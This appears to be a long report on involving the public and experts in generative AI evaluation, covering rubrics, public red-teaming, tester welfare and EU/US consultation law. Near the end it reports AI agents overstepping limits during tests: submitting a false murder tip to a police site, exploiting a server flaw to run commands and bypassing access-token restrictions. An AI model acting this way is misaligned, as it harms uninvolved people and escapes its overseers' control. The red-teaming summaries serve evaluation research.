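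Johnson and colleagues suggest that a developer could let a model draft each rubric, ask a few community members to check it, and hold full workshops only if they find serious mistakes. This approach would have saved work on the saree and exposed the problem with the notetaker's screen. It is a sensible way to set priorities, but people who correct a finished draft may overlook what it omits, such as the drum's black disc. Community members could also score a small batch of pictures whenever the developer changes the automated judge, to check whether its scores still match their views.

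Johnson and colleagues describe their workshops as consultation in Arnstein's sense, and they warn that participants may never see better pictures as a result.

### Professionals as validators

Outsiders can also check a test that researchers have already drafted. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) piloted a benchmark on the human right to water. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. In one invented scenario, residents of an informal settlement depend on standpipes that are often dry, while the state spends its money on industrial projects. The model has to identify the kind of violation, choose the treaty article that applies, rank the relevant rules and propose remedies. The benchmark's definition of harm comes from international law, not from what most people prefer.

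Thais and colleagues recruited 16 people with human rights experience to judge whether the scenarios were realistic and the questions were sound. Ten came through technology policy networks and six through personal contacts. They received an acknowledgement but no pay, and so many dropped out that three of the nine scenarios got no ratings. Reviewers mostly found the other six authentic. Their ratings were favourable more often for questions about recalling rules (91 per cent) than for questions about applying them (63 per cent).

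In May 2026, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 scored between 51 and 58 per cent overall. Their marks for remedies, 52 to 63 per cent, are unreliable because the automatic scorer had no consistent human standard to match. When two people marked 40 of the models' answers to calibrate the scorer, their pass-or-fail verdicts agreed barely more often than they would by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.02, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

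People who live without clean water may know better than human rights specialists whether a proposed remedy would reach them, but the project didn't recruit anyone for that experience. It was reasonable to ask the specialists which treaty article applies.

### Public red-teaming

Rubrics and benchmarks test for faults that someone has already thought of. Red-teaming can find others, and since 2023 several organisers have opened it to people outside the AI companies. At the DEF CON hacker conference that year, thousands of visitors tried to make chatbots misbehave, according to an attendee's account in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Red Teaming Large Language Models at DEF CON 31*. AI companies worked on the event with the White House, community colleges and civil society groups.

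The organisers' paper, which covers eight models and is quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, argues that bias and other social harms depend on context, and that a large public can supply more of that context. The argument is sound, although visitors to a hacker conference are not typical of the public. After the event, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) still identified significant open questions about what AI red-teaming means and what it can do for regulation.

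In autumn 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held an online exercise open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. They tested three language models for harmful advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers to examine products from four companies or other model owners at a security conference in October.

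This selection favoured people who were good at breaking models. They may find more faults than the average citizen, but someone with a severe food allergy might have noticed different ones in the meal planner. NIST had also set the scenarios, so the public joined after the organisers had decided which failures to look for.

The testers at the conference found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. One participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report they wrote never came out. The Decoder says the reasons were reportedly political. The companies may have fixed the faults, but without the report, outsiders can't check and other developers can't learn from the findings.

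### Singapore's multicountry exercise

In Singapore, participants helped to define the harm before they tested for it. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an exercise on cultural bias in late 2024. Fifty-four experts from nine Asian countries took part in Singapore, and another 308 people from seven countries joined online. Before the event, the experts chose the three kinds of bias that worried them most in their own countries. The Indian experts added caste to the organisers' list, and the South Koreans added physical appearance. The Vietnamese experts explained that age prejudice in their country tends to hurt the young.

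Participants then put everyday requests to four models, including Claude and Llama, in English and in regional languages. Over the two rounds they flagged 5,313 conversations as biased, and annotators accepted 3,222 of them (61 per cent). In one, a user asked in Hindi where in India a neighbour who cooked smelly food was from, and the model named the state of Uttar Pradesh.

IMDA stresses that 86 per cent of the accepted cases from the in-person round took only one prompt. But participants earned three points for a success with one prompt and one point for a success with three, so they had good reason to use fewer prompts. Sixty-nine per cent of the cases were in regional languages, but IMDA acknowledges that participants' language skills influenced this. Neither figure measures how often the models are biased, because both leave out conversations in which no bias appeared.

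The disputes over what counted as harm are more informative. A model suggested cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner, and a participant flagged the answer as not inclusive enough. IMDA thought it might be wrong to penalise the model, since many Indians look for a partner from their own region. In the in-person round, a single annotator for each country's own language had to label each answer as harmful or not harmful. Some annotators would have considered using a sliding scale instead.

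IMDA describes the in-person participants as mainly cultural and linguistic experts. But the University of Tokyo (2024) reports that Japan's six participants came from two universities, two AI institutes and a deep-learning association. Experts of either kind can recognise a stereotype about poor or rural people without belonging to the group it hurts.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) lists the exercise among its "bright spots" for testing across languages and cultures. IMDA planned to turn the data into benchmarks, which would let developers repeat the tests without gathering the experts again. Building benchmarks is probably the best use of such an event, provided they include the disputed cases and don't present one annotator's verdict as a country's opinion. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that public red-teaming produces useful results and can spread to other countries, but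 several of them work for Humane Intelligence or IMDA, which ran the exercise.

In the next edition, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to make simulated apps reveal protected data. One participant needed more than an hour to extract the data in English, while the same app revealed it immediately in Khmer. That is only one person and one app, but testing in English alone would have missed the fault. The new task also avoided arguments among annotators, because it was clear whether the data had leaked. But it gave participants less say in what should count as a fault.

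*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, examines whether red-teaming exercises protect the public or use it as a resource. It proposes that people do more than test finished systems. By that standard, the workshops before Singapore's first exercise were more valuable than the points participants scored during it.

### Who does the testing inside organisations

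Kennedy and colleagues note that most people who can red-team at scale work for AI companies, so much depends on how those companies organise the work. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. The interviewees included company staff, contractors and university researchers.

Testing mostly began after developers had finished the software, sometimes just before its release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive changes and a delayed launch. One tester's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Another tester's team found that it could interrupt the sensors of a weather-forecasting system, and furious managers ordered the team to stop.

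The testers often had little authority to resist. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another team consisted of four part-time interns. Exposure to violent and sexual material added to the strain.

Ren and colleagues found that few testers used research on users to decide what harms to look for. When asked whom they were protecting, the testers gave vague answers. One tester checked a social media bot against a list of forbidden keywords. An engineer at an online retailer said that the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, so that regulators would target another company.

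Seventeen interviews can't show how common these problems are, and lists of forbidden words may matter more in China than elsewhere. Some organisations took more care. For example, a company testing a therapy chatbot sent a counsellor when a test user showed signs of distress. But the interviews show how a company can have a red team and still learn little from it. To be useful, the team must start early and report to someone who can delay the release.

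The prompts that testers use can also limit what they find. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who create or evaluate datasets for red-teaming. The practitioners' idea of risk tended to leave out the setting, the type of interaction and the particular user. Because other teams reuse these datasets, later tests can miss harms that the first team overlooked.

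### Whose judgment of harm should count?

Lived experience is the best basis for judging what a fault does to the people it affects. A few people can be enough. If a blind person explains that a notetaker with only a screen is useless, it doesn't matter how many sighted people disagree. A representative sample would be a poor choice, since most of its members would probably accept a picture of a walking stick as a guide cane. But people know their own situation best, and someone with a plain white cane may not know what a red band means to a deafblind person, so the organiser needs a varied group of affected people more than a large one.

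Professional expertise matters most when the people at risk can't see the harm themselves. A patient may be happy with a chatbot's advice to combine two medicines that a pharmacist would know are dangerous together. Experts should also run the tests that would be unsafe to open to the public, such as tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

Experts can still misjudge how people will use a product. Psychologists advised the makers of the therapy chatbot in Ren and colleagues' study, and the standard questionnaires it used were sound. But users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI asked the questions, so the company shortened them. A few early sessions with users would probably have revealed the problem.

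A survey of a representative sample, with questions worded in several ways, is the right basis for deciding how much of a known risk everyone should bear. One such decision is how readily a chatbot should refuse medical questions. Pharmacists can estimate the danger of answering, but they have no special authority to decide how many harmless questions the chatbot should refuse in order to avoid it.

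Many evaluations need all three groups. For the medical chatbot, patients could describe the failures that hurt them, pharmacists could mark the dangerous answers, and a sample of the public could help decide when the chatbot should refuse to answer. The developer should report each group's judgments separately. If people in Bihar see nothing wrong with the advice to look for a partner nearby, but people elsewhere in India call it biased, averaging their ratings would make it look mildly harmful, which neither group believes.

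## What is owed to the people who give their views?

A patient who helps test a medical chatbot spends an afternoon on it and probably shares some details about an illness. Someone who tests a chatbot for racism may spend that afternoon reading insults about their own family. Organisers owe these people informed consent, protection from harm, fair pay, privacy, the freedom to stop, and an account of what happened to their answers. These duties come mostly from medical and social research and long predate generative AI, but they are harder to meet now because nobody knows exactly what a model will write and because a developer can reuse the answers long after the session.

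### Consent to something nobody has seen

People give informed consent when they agree freely, knowing what the task is, how it might affect them and who will use their answers. The organiser of an ordinary survey can show them all the questions beforehand, but the organiser of a red-teaming session cannot show them all the material because the model generates it during the session.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul to try to make chatbots express prejudice against people like them. Participants noted 17 cases in which the chatbot added a prejudice that they had not put into the prompt, and 11 in which it offered to make the insults worse. Because no one knows a chatbot's exact words in advance, people can consent only to the kind of content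 they might see. The researchers therefore used the recruitment notice to warn of offensive material, explained the risk again just before the session, and continued only with those who agreed a second time.

Consent is harder still when an AI asks the questions. In *Activating the Annotator* (October 2026), Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed tested an AI interviewer on annotators, the people who label examples for AI systems. All 104 annotators judged ambiguous, possibly hateful posts about immigration, religion or gender. Before they started, 60 of them read about a public dispute, such as a boycott of a bakery that celebrated a minority's religious holiday, and answered about five questions from the AI on how it related to their own lives. The AI turned their replies into a first-person account they could reread while they worked.

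These participants knew that the study was about lived experience. But the interviewer steered the conversation towards seven subjects, including disability, sexuality and money, and had instructions never to name these subjects. Several people described discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility, which they could hardly have expected a story about a bakery to lead to.

The interview affected the labels. Interviewed annotators called 17.3 per cent of posts clearly harmful, compared with 9.5 per cent for those who weren't interviewed, and they agreed with one another slightly less. Munir and colleagues see the disagreement as useful, because people with different backgrounds notice different things. The effect is probably smaller on ordinary posts, since the researchers chose all 30 posts to divide opinion. Some annotators may also have guessed what the researchers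 were looking for.

The paper acknowledges that the emotional burden was "deliberately incurred by the design". To limit it, the interviewer stopped after five answers and was not supposed to press people who said little about sensitive subjects. But another rule required it to ask for a concrete memory whenever a reply had fewer than 12 words. A short reply is often a polite way of declining to answer, so the interviewer should have offered to change the subject.

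### What testing for prejudice did to the testers

Kim and colleagues measured how such work affects people. In South Korea, *jibangdae* is a derogatory word for universities outside the Seoul area. Employers may rate graduates of these universities lower for the same performance, and the stigma extends to dating and marriage.

The researchers advertised on two online forums, and 117 people expressed interest. Applicants described their experience of the stereotype and filled in a questionnaire on trauma symptoms. The researchers excluded seven people who showed signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep, and told them where to find counselling. They then selected 20 participants and paid each of them $38 for an online session of 120 to 150 minutes.

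The session began with 20 minutes of training. Participants then spent 45 minutes trying to provoke a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, while researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. A short breathing exercise, an interview and a debriefing followed. Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. Many drew on their own lives. For instance, a private tutor asked the chatbot to play a parent gossiping about a *jibangdae* tutor after an interview, and the chatbot added that he looked shabby.

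Participants completed five questionnaires immediately before and after the 45 minutes:

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Change | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Units of Distress Scale | Distress at that moment, from 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Korean Positive and Negative Affect Scale | Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| | Positive emotions | No clear change | – | 0.708 |
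| Stigma Consciousness Questionnaire | Expecting others to judge one by one's university | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective Self-Esteem Scale | Regard for one's group, and belief that others value it | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale | Regard for oneself | No clear change | – | 0.241 |

The effect size (Cohen's d) is the average change divided by how much the changes varied between people. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this big if the task had no effect. Participants completed a sixth questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, only at the end, and rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10.

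Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. They described a pounding heart, shame, or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Several took the chatbot's insults as evidence of what other people secretly think. One said, "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me." Another man felt ashamed that he had repeatedly tried to get the chatbot to call him inferior, even though it never did.

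Even so, most participants were willing to do it again, and 14 thought the 45 minutes were too short. They were proud of their successful attacks and glad to talk about a subject they could rarely raise. Many were surprised at how readily a chatbot went along with prejudice, and said they would trust its answers less. They also hoped their work would protect others from the same stereotype.

The study had no comparison group and no follow-up. It shows that these 20 people were more distressed after the task than before it, and a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that they thought less of their group is weaker, because Kim and colleagues tested ten scales and subscales, and a p-value of 0.049 would not be significant after the usual correction for that many tests.

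The study also cannot show that being the target of the insults caused the distress. Graduates of elite universities might have felt just as bad after spending 45 minutes getting a chatbot to produce cruel remarks. Participants completed the second set of questionnaires before the breathing exercise and the debriefing, so nobody knows whether these helped or how long the distress lasted. Screening had also removed the applicants at highest risk, so people recruited without it could fare worse.

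The evidence for these benefits comes from interviews with the same team that had just explained why the work mattered, and scores for positive emotions did not rise. Participants may well have learned something valuable, but Kim and colleagues' word "empowerment" seems too strong, because participants gained no say over the chatbots they tested.

The paper's task counted only discriminatory answers as successes, so participants had to be hurt to do well. Several felt relieved, even moved, when a chatbot defended them. The paper suggests that organisers count good answers as findings too, which would cost almost nothing and give developers examples of what to aim for.

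### Safeguards from other professions

A researcher can look after 20 volunteers for one afternoon, but some people red-team AI models for a living. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teaming differs from reading harmful content because testers help to create the content. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, a tester may have to think and write like a white supremacist.

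Knowing that they are dealing with a machine does not fully protect people from stress. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. Their bodies showed signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker, but still measurable, when she communicated only by text.

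The paper looks for safeguards in four professions that face part of the same problem:

| Profession | What it has in common with red-teaming | Safeguards that testers could adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing cruel or traumatised people | A routine for leaving the role, separate accounts for testing, and talking with colleagues about how it felt |
| Therapists | Thinking constantly about harm | Varied assignments, so that nobody deals with one kind of harm all the time |
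| Conflict photographers | Recording disturbing scenes | Limiting exposure as if it were radiation, a personal list of warning signs, and a staff contact who knows the job |
| Content moderators | Reviewing disturbing material repeatedly | Smaller images without sound, paid peer supporters, confidential care, and news of what the work achieved |

Pendse and colleagues did not test these safeguards on red-teamers. The most useful evidence comes from content moderators. In a survey of 188 of them, 93.1 per cent had moderate to severe distress. Moderators who talked to their colleagues tended to be less distressed, while those who used mental health services were not significantly less distressed. This suggests that a helpline number is not enough, though it doesn't prove that counselling fails, since the most distressed people are probably the most likely to seek it.

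Someone who comes to a single consultation has no colleagues to talk to afterwards. The organiser could hold a paid group debriefing, ideally led by someone who has done the same task, and put participants in touch with one another if they wish.

### Pay and working conditions

Kim and colleagues paid about $15 to $19 an hour, roughly twice the South Korean minimum wage. Munir and colleagues paid 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour. That is above the minimum set by Prolific, the platform they used, but the lower end is below the minimum wage in Ontario, where the researchers work. Neither rate looks generous for work that draws on painful memories. Some projects pay nothing, including the benchmark on the right to water, which lost many of its volunteer reviewers.

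Evidence on commercial data work is patchier. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. OpenAI's contract with their employer, Sama, set a rate of $12.50 an hour. In September 2025, *The Guardian* reported starting pay of $16 an hour for raters in the United States who checked Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic. One rater said nobody had warned her about distressing content. These reports cover particular contracts and don't give an average for the industry.

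Working conditions vary as much as pay. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) lists contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowd workers and ordinary users among those who test models, and notes that non-disclosure agreements often prevent researchers from seeing the work. The same agreements make it risky for workers to complain. According to Pendse and colleagues, many contract workers lack adequate health insurance. One content moderator had to ask the full-time employees at her company for money to see her psychiatrist.

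The paper proposes a professional organisation like SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, whose members can qualify for health insurance by earning about $27,540 or working a set number of days. Red-teamers could then keep their insurance when they move between companies. This would probably help them more than breathing exercises, though it would take far longer to arrange.

Generative AI also makes it harder to say what an answer is worth. A developer pays once for a rating or a criterion and can then use it to train or score several models. Royalties would be impractical because no one can reliably measure what a single rating contributed. A more realistic standard is to pay at least the local rate for skilled work and count participants' training, breaks and debriefing as working time.

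### Answers that become training data

Organisers used to protect participants' privacy mainly by keeping names out of the report and locking the files away. With generative AI, organisers also have a reason to keep using the answers. OpenAI, for example, reused its survey participants' criteria as rubrics months later. A consent form should mention such later uses, and an organiser that cannot foresee them should ask for consent again before reusing the answers.

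Personal stories are especially tempting to reuse. Munir and colleagues suggest that a platform could interview each worker once per subject and keep the account for later tasks. They also consider these accounts useful for models that predict how particular annotators would label something. A worker who described religious hostility in order to judge ten posts could thus help build a system that imitates their judgment. The researchers sent the study's conversations through two outside companies' services. They planned to check the accounts for identifying details before releasing them, but people who know a participant may recognise the story even without a name.

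It is hard to keep participants anonymous when the group is small. Kim and colleagues removed identifying information from their data, yet their paper lists most participants' age, gender and field of study or work next to the codes used for their quotations. A coworker who knew that a 38-year-old architect had taken part could probably find out what she said about discrimination. Broader age bands would have protected her without meaningfully weakening the research.

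*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, by Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025), advises that nothing derived from research data be used outside research. Applied strictly, this advice would stop a company from training a commercial model on stories people had told university researchers. But the playbook is only guidance, and some participants want companies to use their answers. It is best to ask for separate permission for the study, for publication and for training, and to pay people the same whatever they agree to.

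### Freedom to stop

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could stop at any time and still receive the full $38. This matters because people who would lose their fee by leaving are not entirely free to leave. One person ended the task ten minutes early.

Five people had worrying reactions, but only one asked to stop. People who believe they are protecting others, or who are close to a successful attack, may carry on when they shouldn't. The organiser therefore has to watch for distress and be willing to end the session. This is feasible with 20 participants on video calls, but much harder with thousands of annotators working alone at home.

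Participants may also want to withdraw their answers. An organiser can delete an answer from a spreadsheet, but removing its influence from a trained model is difficult and may require retraining it. Organisers should therefore set a withdrawal deadline that falls before training starts, and tell participants plainly that they can't withdraw after it.

### An account of what happened to the answers

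A participant in Kim and colleagues' study hoped that her wounds would help to make AI more ethical. That can happen only if a developer reads the conversations and acts on them. Participants deserve to know whether anyone did, especially when they put up with the insults because they hoped for a result.

Feedback also benefits the people who do this work. Pendse and colleagues report that content moderators felt best about their jobs when they learned that they had helped to save someone, but that they seldom found out whether they had. The paper suggests telling red-teamers which safety features came from their findings.

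A developer of generative AI often can't tell whether one person's objection changed the model, because it trains the model on a great many examples at once. It can still report whether it reproduced each fault that participants found, added it to a test, changed a rule or decided to do nothing. It can also run the participants' prompts on the next model and send them the results. If a fault is too dangerous to publish, the developer can at least tell the person who found it that it has been fixed.

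### Who checks the organiser?

At universities, an ethics committee, often called an institutional review board, reviews research on people before it begins. Such committees approved the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Munir and colleagues. Companies often don't have to get this review. In the United States, the main federal rules cover research that the government conducts or funds, and they define research as work meant to produce generalisable knowledge. They usually don't cover a privately funded company that wants to improve its own chatbot, or a city that asks residents about one. Laws on privacy, employment and workplace safety still apply, but they don't require an independent person to consider beforehand whether the consultation is worth the distress it may cause.

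An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich showed that having a committee is not enough either. In April 2025, the moderators of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, announced that the researchers had been testing AI persuasion on its users for months. AI-run accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that they were run by AI. Some posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some of the comments, another model had inferred the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts so that the argument could appeal to them. The instructions to that model included the false claim that the users had given informed consent.

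The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project a year earlier. It called this part of the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers went ahead. The university said the committee's advice was not legally binding. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher, the team decided not to publish, and the committee announced stricter reviews.

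The researchers argued that people would have reacted differently if they had known they were talking to an AI, and that society needs to know how persuasive such systems are. Both points have some merit. Ethics committees sometimes allow deception, but they normally expect low risk and a prompt explanation afterwards. The researchers used people who had come to the forum for an honest argument, some of whom may have confided in an AI posing as a rape survivor. They could instead have recruited volunteers for a study of online debate and told them about the AI at the end.

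A company could run a risky experiment on its own platform without asking any committee. The simplest remedy is for companies and public bodies to submit risky exercises to an independent board that can reject them. Any session that exposes people to abuse, asks about trauma or deceives them needs this review, whoever runs it, but a survey about a chatbot's tone does not.

### People who never agreed to take part

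The Reddit users at least knew they were in a conversation. AI agents can now involve people who have no contact with the testers in a test. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a real case.

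Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. In a statement, they reminded technology companies that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, in which models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That judgment seems fair for the false tip, but the low impact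 was partly luck, because a detective could have spent days on the tip or called the victim's family.

Outside evaluators have had the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

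The people behind a website can't consent to a test they have never heard of, so the developer has to keep the test away from them. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests, and Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A copy of the police form on a closed network would have revealed the same behaviour. If a test needs a live site, the developer should get the owner's permission first, check the model's submissions every day, and tell anyone affected within days.

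## Who must be consulted before a generative AI system is put to use?

Few laws require an organisation to consult affected people before it puts a generative AI system to use. More often, the law requires the organisation to inform people or assess the risks to them, and lets it decide whether to ask for their views. Employees have the strongest rights, which come mainly from labour law rather than laws about AI.

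Whether an organisation must consult anyone can depend on a single word or phrase. In EU legislation, "shall" creates a duty, "could" only marks a suggestion, and "where appropriate" lets the organisation judge whether a duty arises. American federal memoranda draw a similar distinction between "must" and "should".

| Rule | Who has to act | What they have to do | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
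| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk | "Shall seek the views" of the people concerned or their representatives, "where appropriate" | Yes, since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Employers that use a high-risk system at work | "Shall inform" workers' representatives and affected workers | No, postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | "Shall perform" an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights | No, postponed to December 2027 |
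| AI Act, Recital 96 | The same organisations | "Could involve" stakeholders in that assessment, "where appropriate" | Not binding |
| US memorandum M-24-10 | Federal agencies | Must consult affected communities | No, replaced in April 2025 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Must seek feedback from end users and the public, where appropriate | Yes |

### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to carry out an impact assessment before using personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. A hospital would normally need one before using a language model to summarise patients' records. Article 35(9) also requires the hospital to seek the patients' views where appropriate, "without prejudice to the protection of commercial or public interests" or to security.

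That leaves organisations plenty of room not to ask. Guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 narrow it a little. Under them, an organisation that decides against seeking views should record why. Its reason might be, for instance, that asking would reveal confidential business plans or be disproportionate. It should also record its reasons if it asks and then goes against the answers. But the GDPR does not require organisations to publish their assessments, so outsiders rarely see these reasons.

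The duty is also limited to people whose data the system uses. In the hospital, that includes a patient's sister if the record mentions her illness, but not the typist who used to write the summaries, unless her own data goes into the system.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sift job applications, assess creditworthiness or help decide who qualifies for public benefits. A general-purpose model becomes part of a high-risk system when someone builds it into a tool for one of these purposes. The model's developer has separate duties, which the EU's Code of Practice covers. Most office chatbots are not high-risk. The invented city's benefits chatbot would probably not be high-risk either, because the city limited it to explaining rules and forms, but it would be if it assessed claims.

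Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace (Springlex, 2024). The article doesn't require employers to ask for the workers' views. The law firm Freshfields considered it unclear whether this is a new duty or only a reference to national rules. *Recital 92*, on the European Commission's website, suggests that it is new, because workers still need this information where the conditions for consulting them under other laws are not met. The recital also leaves existing rights to consultation intact.

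artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* requires an assessment only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private retailer that uses a model to reject job applicants does not need one. Organisations that do must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to those people, the human oversight, and what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They must send the results to the national authority.

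The article doesn't require consultation. Only *Recital 96*, on the European Commission's website, suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties.

The European Parliament's 2023 amendments, available on EUR-Lex, proposed much stricter duties, none of which are in the final Act. Employers would have had to consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement". Deployers other than small and medium-sized firms would have had to involve representatives of affected groups in the assessment as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond. Any deployer that could not produce a detailed plan to reduce the risks would have had to refrain from using the system.

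*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, warns that without firmer rules on public input the assessments will feed a "tick box culture". This danger is real because the Act requires the EU's AI Office to write a questionnaire to help deployers comply "in a simplified manner". If the form has no questions about whom the deployer consulted and what changed as a result, many deployers probably won't consult anyone.

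### What the EU postponed

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and benefits. Article 27 covers only listed uses, so it also applies from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

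The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms that the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards by then. A missing technical standard is a good reason to delay a duty to test accuracy, but a weaker reason to delay telling employees that an AI system will assess them, since that takes a letter and a meeting.

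If a system was on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules cover it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that starts using a benefits system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without an Article 27 assessment.

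The Omnibus also lets deployers reuse parts of a GDPR assessment in the new one. This could help affected people slightly, because a deployer that sought their views under the GDPR could reuse those views. But a deployer that didn't consult anyone could also reuse its explanation for not doing so.

### The American memoranda

For a year, American federal agencies had a clear duty to consult people about AI that affected their rights. The duty came from *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memo known as M-24-10 that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued under the Biden administration. Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI* explains that agencies had to consult affected communities and the public and incorporate their feedback. The memo said agencies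 "must" consult, but only that they "should" stop using a system if they concluded from the feedback that it did more harm than good.

The Trump administration replaced these rules in April 2025 with M-25-21. The new memorandum still requires agencies to seek feedback, where appropriate, from end users and the public, but it no longer specifically mentions affected communities. The end users of a government system are often officials, so an agency could test the system with its own caseworkers, invite comments online and never approach the claimants whose cases it handles.

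JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that the new rules merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into a narrower one called "high-impact". The Office of Management and Budget defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, even if a human reviews them. Agencies must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum requirements. These include human oversight and a way to appeal, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Agencies can waive requirements, but must publish the waiver with a justification.

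Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them and, where possible, people can choose whether to take part. This exemption covers the period when feedback could most easily change a system. A French court has treated pilots differently.

### Two courts on consulting employees

In many European countries, employees elect a works council to represent them. Its powers over AI depend on national law and on how the employer introduces the technology.

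In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT. The company had published guidelines on its intranet but had not installed the program. Employees used it in a browser, with private accounts, and paid any costs themselves. The works council asked for an emergency order requiring the company to block ChatGPT and withdraw the guidelines. It relied on codetermination, a German right under which an employer needs the council's agreement to certain measures, including rules on workplace conduct and technology that can monitor employees.

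The court decided that the guidelines concerned how employees did their work, which an employer may regulate alone. It also found that the employer could not use ChatGPT to monitor anyone, because the employer had no access to the private accounts. The company already had an agreement with the council about browsers. The result would probably have been different with company accounts that recorded who logged in and what they typed. The ruling did not change German employers' separate duty to inform the council about planned uses of AI and discuss them with it.

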